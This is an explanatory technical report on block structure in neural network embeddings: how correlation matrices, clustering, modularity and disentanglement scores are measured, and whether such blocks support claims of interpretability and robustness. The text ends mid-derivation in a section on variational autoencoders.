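# Block structure in neural embeddings: does it make models easier to interpret and more robust?

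## Embeddings, correlation matrices and what a block means

An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input, such as an image or a sentence, at one of its layers. In some networks these numbers fall into groups. Numbers in the same group rise and fall together from input to input, while numbers in different groups vary almost separately. A table of their correlations then shows square blocks of large values along its diagonal, and researchers call such a table block-diagonal. Several authors argue that this structure makes a network easier to understand and harder to disturb, but they do not all use the same table, and what a block means can differ greatly from one table to another.

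### Dimensions, features and correlation

Each number in an embedding is one of its dimensions, usually the output of a single neuron. Real embeddings are long. For example, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses an OpenAI text model that turns a scientific paper's abstract into 1,536 numbers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red. It may have its own neuron, but often it corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed mixture of many dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the best-known example, which is that in some word embeddings, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". Some direction must therefore represent gender. Many papers also use "feature" for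 a single dimension, so their "feature correlation matrix" holds correlations between dimensions.

To find out whether dimensions *i* and *j* vary together, a researcher runs many inputs through the network and records both values each time. Their covariance is the average, over all the inputs, of

(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ) × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

The covariance is positive when the two dimensions tend to be above their means on the same inputs, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The covariance of a dimension with itself is its variance, whose square root is the standard deviation. Covariance depends on scale, so doubling every value of one dimension doubles its covariance with the other. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations removes the scale and gives the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1. The square of the correlation is the share of one dimension's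 variance that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for.

Suppose an embedding has four dimensions. Dimensions 1 and 2 both track how round an object is, and dimensions 3 and 4 both track how red it is. The correlation is 0.9 inside each pair and 0.05 across pairs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **2** | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
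| **3** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| **4** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Dimension 1 predicts 81% of the variance of dimension 2 and a quarter of one percent of the variance of dimension 3. The two blocks are plain to see, but only because of the order of the rows. Neurons in a layer have no natural order, and an engineer could renumber them, moving their connections along with them, without changing anything the network computes. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4 the same correlations look like this:

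| | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| **3** | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| **2** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| **4** | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Swapping the two middle rows and the two middle columns makes the blocks visible again. The blocks show in 8 of the 24 possible orders of four dimensions. With hundreds of dimensions, nobody can find such an order by eye, so researchers use a clustering algorithm to choose one. These algorithms find some grouping even in noise, which is one reason researchers need scores and tests for blocks.

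### Superposition, interference and sparse autoencoders

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition and demonstrated it by training very small networks on artificial data. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, it kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five.

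The result can be drawn as five arrows of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. The page is the two-dimensional embedding space, and each arrow is the direction of one feature. Multiplying the embedding by a feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. This sum is the inner product, and for two arrows of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, its own reading is 1. The readings for its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, are 0.31 although those features are absent, and the readings for the two features on the far side are −0.81. These false readings are called interference. A network can set the negative readings to zero with a simple non-linear step, and the positive ones do little harm as long as features seldom occur together.

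Real features do occur together, and when they do, interference between them is not purely harmful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to store which words occur in passages of internet text. They found that related words formed clusters, which the standard account of superposition does not explain.

Since the features in superposition outnumber the neurons, researchers look for them with a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It turns an embedding *x* into a much longer list *h*, nearly all zeros, then rebuilds the embedding as a sum of learned directions weighted by the entries of *h*. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a form in which training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt embedding plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in *h*. The learned directions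 form a dictionary, and a direction in it often responds to one recognisable meaning, whereas a single neuron may respond to several unrelated ones. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes SAEs as the most widely used tool for taking embeddings apart, but argues that they overlook the internal geometry of concepts, each of which may need a group of directions.

### Five matrices with blocks

| Matrix | A row stands for | A block is a set of |
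|---|---|---|
| Correlations between dimensions | a dimension | dimensions that rise and fall together |
| Similarities between inputs | an input | inputs with similar embeddings, usually one class |
| Cosines between feature directions | a dictionary entry | directions that overlap |
| Co-activation of dictionary features | a dictionary entry | entries that switch on for the same inputs |
| Connection weights | a neuron in one layer (columns: the next layer) | neurons in adjacent layers with strong links to each other |

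The four-by-four example is a matrix of correlations between dimensions. Gokhale (2025), in *MonoCon*, computed one from 5,000 training images and found pronounced blocks. *Learning Network Representations with Disentangled Graph Auto-Encoder* (2024) offers an unusually clean case, because the data came from four known factors and the correlations among 64 dimensions formed four blocks. Some papers plot cosine similarity instead, as Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) did for 20 dimensions in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means, so two dimensions that are always positive can score high even if they don't vary together. Correlations also depend on the inputs as much as on the network. If the example network were shown only tomatoes and cucumbers, roundness and redness would correlate almost perfectly, and the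 two blocks would merge into one even though no connection had changed.

A similarity matrix over inputs compares examples rather than embedding dimensions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes an ideal in which each group of embeddings lies in its own low-dimensional subspace, at right angles to those of the other groups. To check for this, *Efficient Maximal Coding Rate Reduction by Variational Forms* (2022) sorts the training images by class and plots the inner product of every pair of embeddings. The older and newer versions of a training objective both produced blocks on two image datasets with ten classes, but only the newer version did so on datasets with 100 and 200 classes. Such blocks reveal little about individual dimensions. For example, suppose two classes of equal size have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input matrix has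 two perfect blocks with zeros between them, but the two dimensions have a correlation of −1 because one is 1 exactly when the other is 0.

Cosines between feature directions depend only on the dictionary. If a second pentagon lies in a plane at right angles to the first in four-dimensional space, the ten directions form two blocks of five, because features interfere only with others in the same plane. Co-activation also depends on the data. O'Neill and colleagues counted how often pairs of dictionary entries were active on the same abstract and sorted the entries into "feature families". In their smallest dictionaries, co-activation inside a family was 5.1 times as high as outside for astronomy and 8.4 times for computer science. In the largest, the ratios fell to about 2. Within a family, a broad "parent" entry fires along with each of its narrower "children", but the children seldom fire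 with one another, so the block is partly empty.

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of matrix using a dictionary of about 16,000 entries for Google's language model Gemma-2-2b. They grouped the entries once by cosine and once by co-activation within stretches of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The two groupings agreed better than randomly shuffled ones by 954 standard deviations. The agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't mean the groupings are identical, and neither matrix can replace the other.

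In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) define blocks by connection weights. They divide the neurons of adjacent layers into groups and measure how much of the squared weight lies inside the groups. These blocks limit which neurons can influence which, but they do not guarantee blocks of correlation, because two groups with no link between them will still vary together if their inputs do, as in the tomato and cucumber example.

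### Blocks and disentanglement

An embedding is disentangled when it represents separate factors of the data, such as an object's size and colour, in separate dimensions or groups of dimensions. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) splits this idea into three properties. An embedding is modular if each dimension carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor occupies only one or a few dimensions, and explicit if a simple formula can recover the factors from the embedding.

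Classical methods treat each dimension as a separate unit and try to make the dimensions independent of one another, or at least uncorrelated. Their ideal correlation matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so by that standard each 0.90 in the example is a defect. Someone looking for blocks accepts the 0.90s and treats each pair of correlated dimensions as one unit. Gokhale draws this contrast, describing MonoCon's blocks as disentanglement of higher-order "concepts" instead of individual features.

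There are good reasons to allow groups. Ridgeway and Mozer do not require compactness, and give an object's orientation as an example. If orientation is stored as one number, 359 degrees and 1 degree are far apart although the poses are nearly the same. Storing its sine and cosine instead puts them close together but takes a second dimension. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, object to requiring statistical independence. Skin colour and hair colour are correlated in any realistic set of faces, yet an image generator should be able to change one without changing the other. They call a group of neurons a module if every pattern the group can produce is compatible with every pattern the remaining neurons can produce. Two modules may therefore be correlated in the data and still be separate parts of the network.

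### Why a rotation can create blocks

Rotating an embedding replaces its dimensions with new ones, each a mixture of the old, and keeps all distances and angles between inputs. For every embedding there is a rotation after which no two dimensions are correlated. The new dimensions are its principal components. If each dimension in the four-by-four example has variance 1, they are:

| Component | Mixture | Variance |
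|---|---|---|
| A | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) / 2 | 2.0 |
| B | (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄) / 2 | 1.8 |
| C | (x₁ − x₂) / √2 | 0.1 |
| D | (x₃ − x₄) / √2 | 0.1 |

All the covariances between A, B, C and D are zero, so any groups we sort them into are uncorrelated with each other. But the embedding is no easier to interpret, because the largest component, A, mixes roundness and redness, which the original coordinates kept separate.

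Another rotation replaces A and C with (A + C)/√2 and (A − C)/√2, and B and D with (B + D)/√2 and (B − D)/√2. The new coordinates form two blocks, with a correlation of 0.90 inside one, 0.89 inside the other and exactly zero between them. This matrix looks cleaner than the original, but both blocks mix roundness with redness.

Blocks of correlation are therefore informative when they appear in the network's own coordinates, because nobody chose those coordinates to produce blocks. Something must still have singled the coordinates out. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when the architecture singles it out, for instance by applying a non-linear step to each neuron separately. The training objective often favours no particular basis. Samanta and colleagues prove that if an objective depends only on inner products between embeddings, every rotation of its best solution is equally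 good. Many common objectives are of this kind, so if a network trained with one has blocks that line up with single neurons, something else in the design must have caused that alignment.

Groups found after a rotation can still be meaningful, but they have to pass a stricter test than zero correlation. One such test is independence, which means that the values in one group give no information about the values in the other. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. On an ideal circle of seven evenly spaced points, the horizontal and vertical positions have zero correlation, but they are not independent, because the horizontal position leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one. Rotating the circle does not make them independent, because the points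 still lie on a circle. Engels and colleagues note that if the data have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a rotation can always remove the correlations, and removing them does make the groups independent. Another test is whether each group has a different function. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for rotated groups where switching off each one damages a different ability.

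### The two claims

Golechha and colleagues give two reasons why blocks make a network easier to understand. Separate modules may specialise, so that researchers can study and control them one by one, and methods that trace a computation through a network have less to search. Both reasons depend on the modules having little influence on each other, which a correlation matrix does not measure. Some papers give no argument for the link. *LGD-GCN* (2021), a study of networks that process graphs, takes a more block-like correlation pattern as itself a sign of "enhanced interpretability". Testing whether a person or a program could explain the network any better requires a separate experiment.

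The robustness claim is that blocks make a network harder to disturb. Gokhale writes that MonoCon's efficiency and robustness "stem from a disentangled and modular representation". Samanta and colleagues propose that if each class has its own block of dimensions, a small disturbance will mostly push an embedding into empty space rather than into another class's region. In the four-dimensional example, damage to dimension 1 would also leave a near-copy in dimension 2. But the correlation of 0.05 between roundness and redness describes ordinary inputs, and someone searching for the most harmful change to an image isn't limited to those. The two studies also measure very different things as robustness. Samanta and colleagues tested wrong training labels, corrupted images and deliberate attacks, whereas Gokhale measured how accurately a few principal components from the training data could rebuild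 the embeddings of new images, with no disturbance involved.

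## How block structure, interpretability and robustness are measured

To test whether blocks make a network easier to interpret or more robust, researchers have to measure the blocks separately from interpretability and robustness. Papers often show the blocks only in a clustered heat map, which is easy to misread, but researchers can check it with several numerical scores.

### Drawing a clustered heat map

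Measuring block structure starts with a table of embeddings that has one row per input and one column per dimension. Correlating every pair of columns gives the correlation matrix. Clustering algorithms usually need distances instead of correlations, and *On clustering financial time series* (2016) uses the distance (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated dimensions, 0.5 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones.

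Hierarchical clustering starts with each dimension in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between groups. Average linkage takes the mean distance between their members, and complete linkage takes the largest. In the four-by-four example, dimensions 1 and 2 merge at a distance of 0.05, and so do 3 and 4. The two pairs then merge at 0.475.

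The merges form a tree whose tips are the dimensions. Listing the tips from left to right puts closely related dimensions next to each other, so the researcher arranges the rows and columns in that order and colours each cell by its correlation. Swapping the two branches at any merge gives an equally good order. The example has three merges, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such orders, the same eight in which its blocks are visible. The researcher then cuts the tree at some distance to get definite groups. In the example, any cut between 0.05 and 0.475 gives two groups.

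A real block can still be uninteresting. *AMADA* (2015), which presents a tool for exploring astronomical data, includes a heat map of a simulated galaxy catalogue with a conspicuous red square. The square contains each galaxy's brightness in five wavelength bands, an association the paper calls trivial. A block in an embedding may likewise consist of several near-copies of one number.

### Blocks that appear by chance

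Two unrelated dimensions seldom have a measured correlation of exactly zero. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) puts the standard deviation of these chance correlations at about 1/√*n* for *n* inputs. If a researcher measures 500 unrelated dimensions of a network on 100 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.1, and about two of the 124,750 pairs will correlate above 0.4 by chance. Clustering places the most strongly correlated pairs side by side, so large values gather along the diagonal of the heat map even when the data contain no groups. *Significance analysis and statistical mechanics* (2010) describes the same problem in gene data, where researchers have to separate true clusters from spurious ones that also occur in random data.

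A shuffled control shows how much structure clustering creates by itself. The researcher shuffles the values of each dimension separately, so that every dimension keeps its own values but loses its link to the others, and then repeats the clustering. *The FunGenES Database*, a study of gene activity in mouse stem cells, shuffled the 67 values of each gene probe 100 times. It used the best similarity scores from the shuffled data to set a threshold of 0.85, and kept the 115 clusters above it that had at least three genes. *Identifying statistically significant patterns in gene expression data* (2016) tried a similar method on artificial data with known clusters. Its 10,000 randomised data sets gave a threshold of 0.96 for cutting the cluster tree, and any cut between 0.65 and 1.23 would have recovered the known clusters.

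A hierarchical clustering tree contains many nested groups, and a researcher who tests all of them will get some false positives. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presents a sequential testing procedure that limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole tree.

A shuffled control is a weak test of block structure in a neural network, because shuffling removes all correlation. If image brightness raises every dimension together, the real matrix will score higher than every shuffled one even if it has no separate blocks. Held-out data provide a useful second check. The researcher chooses the order and groups using half of the inputs, then plots the correlations from the other half in the same order. Blocks produced by chance correlations in the first half fade, while stable ones remain.

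But both halves come from the same collection of inputs. If the collection holds only tomatoes and cucumbers, roundness and redness will form one block in each half. Separating them requires new inputs in which the two properties vary independently. The heat map in Gokhale's MonoCon paper used 5,000 images. With that many images, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.014, so chance cannot explain pronounced blocks in the heat map, though the choice of images still could.

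### LGD-GCN and the habit of inspection

*LGD-GCN* goes from a heat map to a claim about interpretability in one sentence. Its network processes graphs, such as citation networks, whose nodes may be linked for several hidden reasons. It sorts each node's neighbours into channels, one for each supposed reason, and joins their outputs end to end in an embedding of 64 numbers. This fixes the order of the dimensions in advance, so a heat map in that order needs no clustering and avoids the problem of chance reordering.

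The test graph combined four random graphs, each with its own 16 classes. LGD-GCN's blocks were clearer than those of DisenGCN, an earlier network of the same type, and became denser in the second layer. Removing the component that passes information between distant but similar nodes weakened the blocks. The paper gives no numerical score for the blocks and infers interpretability from them without testing it. Two terms in the training objective also push the channels apart, so the blocks are partly what the designers trained the network to produce.

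Every node in the artificial graph had a known label for each of the four factors, so the researchers could have tested directly whether each block predicts its own factor and none of the others. They did measure classification, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 84.1% for DisenGCN to 87.2%. This shows that the network is more accurate, but not whether it is easier to understand. Relying on pictures was common at the time. Eastwood and Williams (2018) wrote in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* that visual inspection was still the standard way to evaluate disentanglement.

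### Scores for blocks

The simplest score compares the mean correlation of pairs inside the same block with the mean for pairs in different blocks. In the four-by-four example, these means are 0.90 and 0.05. The calculation should exclude the diagonal, because every dimension correlates perfectly with itself and including these values would raise the inside mean to 0.95. If some correlations are negative, the score should use absolute values so that 0.8 and −0.8 don't cancel.

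Newman's modularity, *Q*, is a score from the study of networks. It treats each dimension as a node and each correlation as the weight of a link:

Q = (1/2m) × Σ (Wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m), summed over all *i* and *j* in the same group

Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between *i* and *j*, kᵢ is the sum of row *i*, and 2m is the sum of the whole matrix. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected weight if the links were random and each node kept its total. With zeros on the diagonal, each row of the example sums to 1 and the whole matrix to 4, so the expected weight is 0.25 everywhere. The eight cells in the two blocks have actual weights that sum to 3.6 and expected weights that sum to 2.0, so Q = (3.6 − 2.0)/4 = 0.4. Putting all four dimensions in one group gives 0, and the wrong pairing, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, gives −0.45.

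The maximum *Q* for two equal groups is 0.5, so 0.4 is high. For ten equal groups the maximum is 0.9, so *Q* is hard to interpret without the number of groups. *Q* also depends on how the diagonal is treated. Leaving the ones on the diagonal in place would change 0.4 to 0.45.

The choice of null model, the rule that supplies the expected weights, is a more serious difficulty. The rule above suits networks of links, but *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) argues that correlations need a different one. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) found that with one null model, the method detected significant groups even in matrices that preserved only each variable's overall strength of correlation, while with another it found none in any of five real data sets. An algorithm that maximises *Q* will usually find some positive value even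 in noise, so the same paper also maximised *Q* on randomised matrices for comparison. Negative correlations can also cancel positive ones in the row sums. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) describes a version of *Q* for correlation matrices. The grouping that maximises it has more correlation than expected inside groups and less than expected across them.

### Effective dimension

Some papers report how many independent directions an embedding uses in practice. They calculate this from the variances of the principal components, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix. In the example, these are 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and 0.1. One method counts the components needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance. The first two components hold 95% of it, but a 99% threshold requires all four because each of the last two holds 2.5%.

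The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

For the example it is 16/7.26, or about 2.2. It would be 4 if all four components had equal variance, and 1 if one component had all the variance.

Neither number can be used to detect blocks. Rotating an embedding leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, so the example's principal components also have an effective dimension of 2.2, even though they are uncorrelated. A low value shows that the dimensions are redundant but not how the redundancy is arranged.

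The measured participation ratio also depends on the number of inputs. For 500 uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance, the true value is 500, but measuring them on 100 inputs gives about 83. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that this bias is severe in small samples. They offer a corrected formula and apply it to brain recordings and a large language model.

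Noise can push the estimate in the other direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) studies token embeddings averaged over many contexts. Errors in those averages add roughly the same amount to every eigenvalue, which makes the dimension look higher. The variance behind that error differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, enough to make comparisons between models unreliable. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and calculates the ratio from the covariance between them, since errors in one half are unrelated to errors in the other.

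### Scores that need known factors

These scores don't show what a block means. When researchers generate the data themselves, they know the factors behind every input, such as the size and colour of a drawn shape, so they can compare each embedding dimension with each factor.

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the mutual information gap (MIG) for this purpose. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, the researcher finds the two dimensions with the most information about it, subtracts the lower amount from the higher, and divides by the factor's entropy, or total uncertainty. The MIG is the average of these results over all factors. It is 1 if each factor is completely determined by one dimension and no other dimension carries any information about it. Chen and colleagues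 wanted the score to fall both when a rotation mixes the factors and when a second dimension repeats information from the best one.

Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores, known together as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train a model to predict each factor from the whole embedding and record how much the prediction relies on each dimension. For the disentanglement of a dimension, they divide up its importance among the factors and calculate

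D = 1 − entropy of the shares, with logarithms to the base of the number of factors

With two factors, a dimension that helps predict only one factor scores 1. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53, and equal shares give 0. Completeness applies the same formula to each dimension's share in predicting one factor, so it is highest when only one dimension contributes. Informativeness is the prediction error.

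Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness correspond closely to Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity, compactness and explicitness. To calculate a dimension's modularity, Ridgeway and Mozer square its mutual information with each factor, add up all the squares except the largest, divide by the largest square and by the number of other factors, and subtract the result from 1. With two factors, a dimension that has 1 bit of information about size and half a bit about colour scores 0.75. They measure explicitness by how well a simple linear classifier recovers the factor values. Their modularity is unrelated to Newman's *Q*, which is also called modularity.

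An embedding can have perfect blocks and the worst possible MIG. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) built artificial embeddings from independent angles and applied the standard scores to them. The completeness values here come from the version of DCI that predicts factors with a random forest, a large set of decision trees.

| Embedding | Blocks in the correlation matrix | Modularity | MIG | Completeness |
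|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of each of four angles | four perfect blocks of two | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Four copies of each of two angles | two perfect blocks of four | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Cosine and sine of each of four angles | none | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The MIG is zero for the copied angles because the two best dimensions for each angle are equally good. The roundness and redness example would score almost as low, since dimensions 1 and 2 both track roundness. A low MIG is therefore not evidence against a block, because the score treats each dimension as a separate unit. A heat map would not show the cosine and sine pairs as groups, even though each pair is meaningful, because the two members of a pair have zero correlation over a full circle.

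A high MIG can also mislead. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that on simple data a network may pack all the factors into a single dimension. That dimension then has much higher mutual information with each factor than any other dimension has, so the MIG is large even though the factors are not separated. *FAVAE* excludes such cases from its experiments.

One solution is to score whole groups. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDLAM*, trained a model on videos of robots and human hands to describe each change between frames with four groups of numbers. Scored group by group, it reached 0.86 for modularity, 0.68 for MIG and 0.88 for DCI, while five earlier models reached at most 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60. But the comparison favours the new model, because Yang and colleagues counted each earlier model's code as a single block, which cannot separate several factors. Their other test, in which changing one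 group left the others almost the same, is more convincing. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, also use several numbers for each factor, but they apply principal component analysis before calculating DCI, following earlier work whose scores are designed for single dimensions.

### How far to trust the scores

Which model ranks best often depends on the score used. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 versions of one network and ranked them by each score. Many pairs of rankings agreed only weakly, and some were nearly the reverse of each other. Jung and colleagues reported that, on a set of car images, their method had the best DCI of eight methods but came fourth on another standard score.

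Random noise can also score highly. Joshi and colleagues tested the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each factor with one dimension and averages the correlations. When there were half as many dimensions as inputs, pure noise scored 0.83. They consider the score unreliable once the number of dimensions exceeds a tenth of the number of inputs. A language model with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred labelled texts far exceeds that limit. They recommend also scoring a random embedding of the same size and reporting both results, much like the shuffled control for heat maps. Carbonneau and colleagues found that the modularity score is also too high for noise, because it divides by the information of the best factor, however small that is.

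An embedding can also score well while leaving factors out. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, the DCI disentanglement score stayed perfect after an embedding had lost nine of its ten factors, which is a reason to report informativeness as well. *DCI-ES* (2022) adds a measure of how powerful a predictor must be to recover the factors, since information that only a large network can extract is of limited use to anyone reading the embedding.

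All these methods assume a list of separate factors, but those factors may be statistically linked. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that this is true of type and colour in a collection of fruit photographs. A dimension that represents one will also carry information about the other, which lowers its modularity even if the network has no defect.

### Tests of interpretability

A disentanglement score measures whether an embedding lines up with factors the researcher has chosen. Interpretability is usually a broader claim, that someone can work out what the network represents or predict what it will do. The most direct evidence comes from experiments with people. Some experiments show volunteers several images that strongly activate a dimension and one that does not, and ask them to find the odd one out. Others give volunteers an explanation of the network and ask them to predict its answers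 to new inputs. To show that blocks help, the experiment needs a comparison network that has no blocks but similar accuracy, and the volunteers should not know which network they are seeing.

Such experiments are slow, so researchers with thousands of features often use language models instead. One model takes texts in which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. A second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, and the score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity. This tests whether the description is accurate, but the method normally scores each feature separately. Randomly reassigning features to blocks would leave every score unchanged, so the method cannot show that the grouping is useful. Description-length scoring, which counts the information needed to explain an embedding, can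 take groups into account.

Interpretation by inspection has no such procedure. The researcher looks at a heat map, or at the inputs that most activate a feature, and names the feature. With an image generator, the researcher can also make a traversal, a series of images in which only one dimension changes. Chen and colleagues accept traversals as illustrations but criticise the weak evaluation behind many claims of disentanglement. The names may be correct, but the person choosing them often knows what the method was supposed to find and also picks the examples.

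Researchers can also test blocks by switching them off. In a double dissociation, switching off each of two blocks damages a different ability. This can justify treating the blocks as separate parts, even if nobody can say what either represents. Conversely, volunteers may understand every dimension of a network whose correlation matrix has no blocks.

### Tests of robustness

The studies of block structure use the word "robustness" for at least five different measurements:

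| Test | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | each test input, by the most harmful small change found | accuracy under attack |
| Random corruption | test inputs, with noise, blur or similar damage | accuracy on the damaged inputs |
| Wrong training labels | some of the labels used in training | accuracy on correctly labelled test inputs |
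| New data distribution | the kind of input | accuracy, or the error of a probe |
| Fidelity of reconstruction | the number of components kept from the embedding | error of the rebuilt embedding |

An attack is far more harmful than random noise of the same size. A simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each) by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker changes each number in proportion to its weight, so that all the changes push the total in the same direction. Random changes of the same overall length mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is smaller by a factor of √3072, or about 55. A network can therefore withstand a lot of noise and still fail under an attack too small to see.

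Resistance to attack doesn't guarantee resistance to every corruption. If no change up to a certain size can alter a network's answer, random noise up to that size can't alter it, but fog or blur usually changes an image by much more. A network can also seem robust only because the attack was weak. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, and after each step brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original. If the error hardly responds to very small changes, PGD has no direction to follow and may fail even though harmful changes exist.

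A network that resists wrong training labels has learned the general pattern instead of memorising each mistake, so its accuracy on clean images stays high. But that accuracy is a poor measure of how close the images lie to the boundary between two classes. When an image lies close to the boundary, an attacker can change the network's prediction by altering the image only slightly.

A model can fail on a new data distribution even when every input is undamaged and correctly labelled. For example, a network trained on tomatoes and cucumbers could learn to recognise red objects by their roundness, which would fail on a strawberry or a green melon. Yang and colleagues tested their grouped model on unfamiliar data with a linear probe, which predicted the robot's movements from the model's code. The code kept more information about the movements than the earlier models' codes did, but the test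 did not show whether a robot would act correctly in the new setting.

Gokhale measured reconstruction fidelity, which involves no disturbance. In the four-by-four example, an embedding rebuilt from the two largest components loses component C, the difference between the two roundness dimensions. If a classifier relies on that difference, it will fail even though the rebuilt embedding looks almost identical to the original. An attacker could also exploit the difference directly. It varies little among ordinary inputs, so a change that is tiny relative to the whole embedding can push it far outside its normal range.

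## Disentangled autoencoders: the first tests of the claim

Autoencoders were an early way to test these ideas on data with known factors. An autoencoder compresses an input into a short embedding and rebuilds the input from it. From about 2017, researchers tried to train autoencoders that give each factor its own dimension. The penalties they used discourage blocks of correlated dimensions, so their results are only indirect evidence for or against the claim about blocks. But some of these models separated groups of factors instead of single ones, and later methods build in such groups from the start.

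### The variational autoencoder and its penalties

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) produces a mean and a standard deviation for every dimension instead of a single value. During training, the VAE draws a random embedding *z* from the bell curves that these numbers describe, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input *x* from it. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

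The expression E[log p(x|z)] is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original input, so it rewards accurate rebuilding. The rest is a penalty. It compares q(z|x), the encoder's bell curves for this input, with a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, whose dimensions are usually independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For one dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

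½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A dimension that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds no penalty, but it carries no information. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 specifies the value precisely and adds a penalty of 3.8. The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1, so encoding precise information adds more to the loss.

The penalty doesn't refer to factors, but it can still favour particular directions because the encoder adds noise to each dimension separately. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) cites a theoretical result by Rolinek and colleagues that this noise pushes VAEs towards directions at right angles to each other, much like principal components. The noise therefore gives the embedding a privileged basis.

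A large β also makes the rebuilt images worse. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, two later methods, put the extra weight only on dependence between dimensions. They pool the embeddings of all inputs into one distribution, q(z), and estimate its total correlation:

TC = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × …)

The total correlation (TC) is zero only if all the dimensions are independent. β-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues proposed along with the MIG, subtracts (β − 1) × TC from the ordinary VAE objective.

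For normally distributed embeddings, total correlation is −½ ln(det R), where det R is the determinant of the correlation matrix. In the four-by-four example from the start of the report, it is 1.66. Setting the 0.05 correlations between roundness and redness to zero leaves it at 1.66, to two decimal places, while setting the 0.90 correlations inside the blocks to zero lowers it to 0.005. Nearly all of the total correlation comes from inside the blocks, so a network trained to reduce it would break them up.

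Researchers expected three benefits from separate factors. Anyone could interpret a dimension by changing it and watching one property of the image change. A disturbance that affected one factor would leave the others readable. And a network trained on blue spheres and red cubes could handle a blue cube.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can be sure of finding the factors from unlabelled data alone. Suppose that size *s* and colour *c* are independent and both follow a standard bell curve. Define two new quantities:

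a = (s + c)/√2 and b = (s − c)/√2

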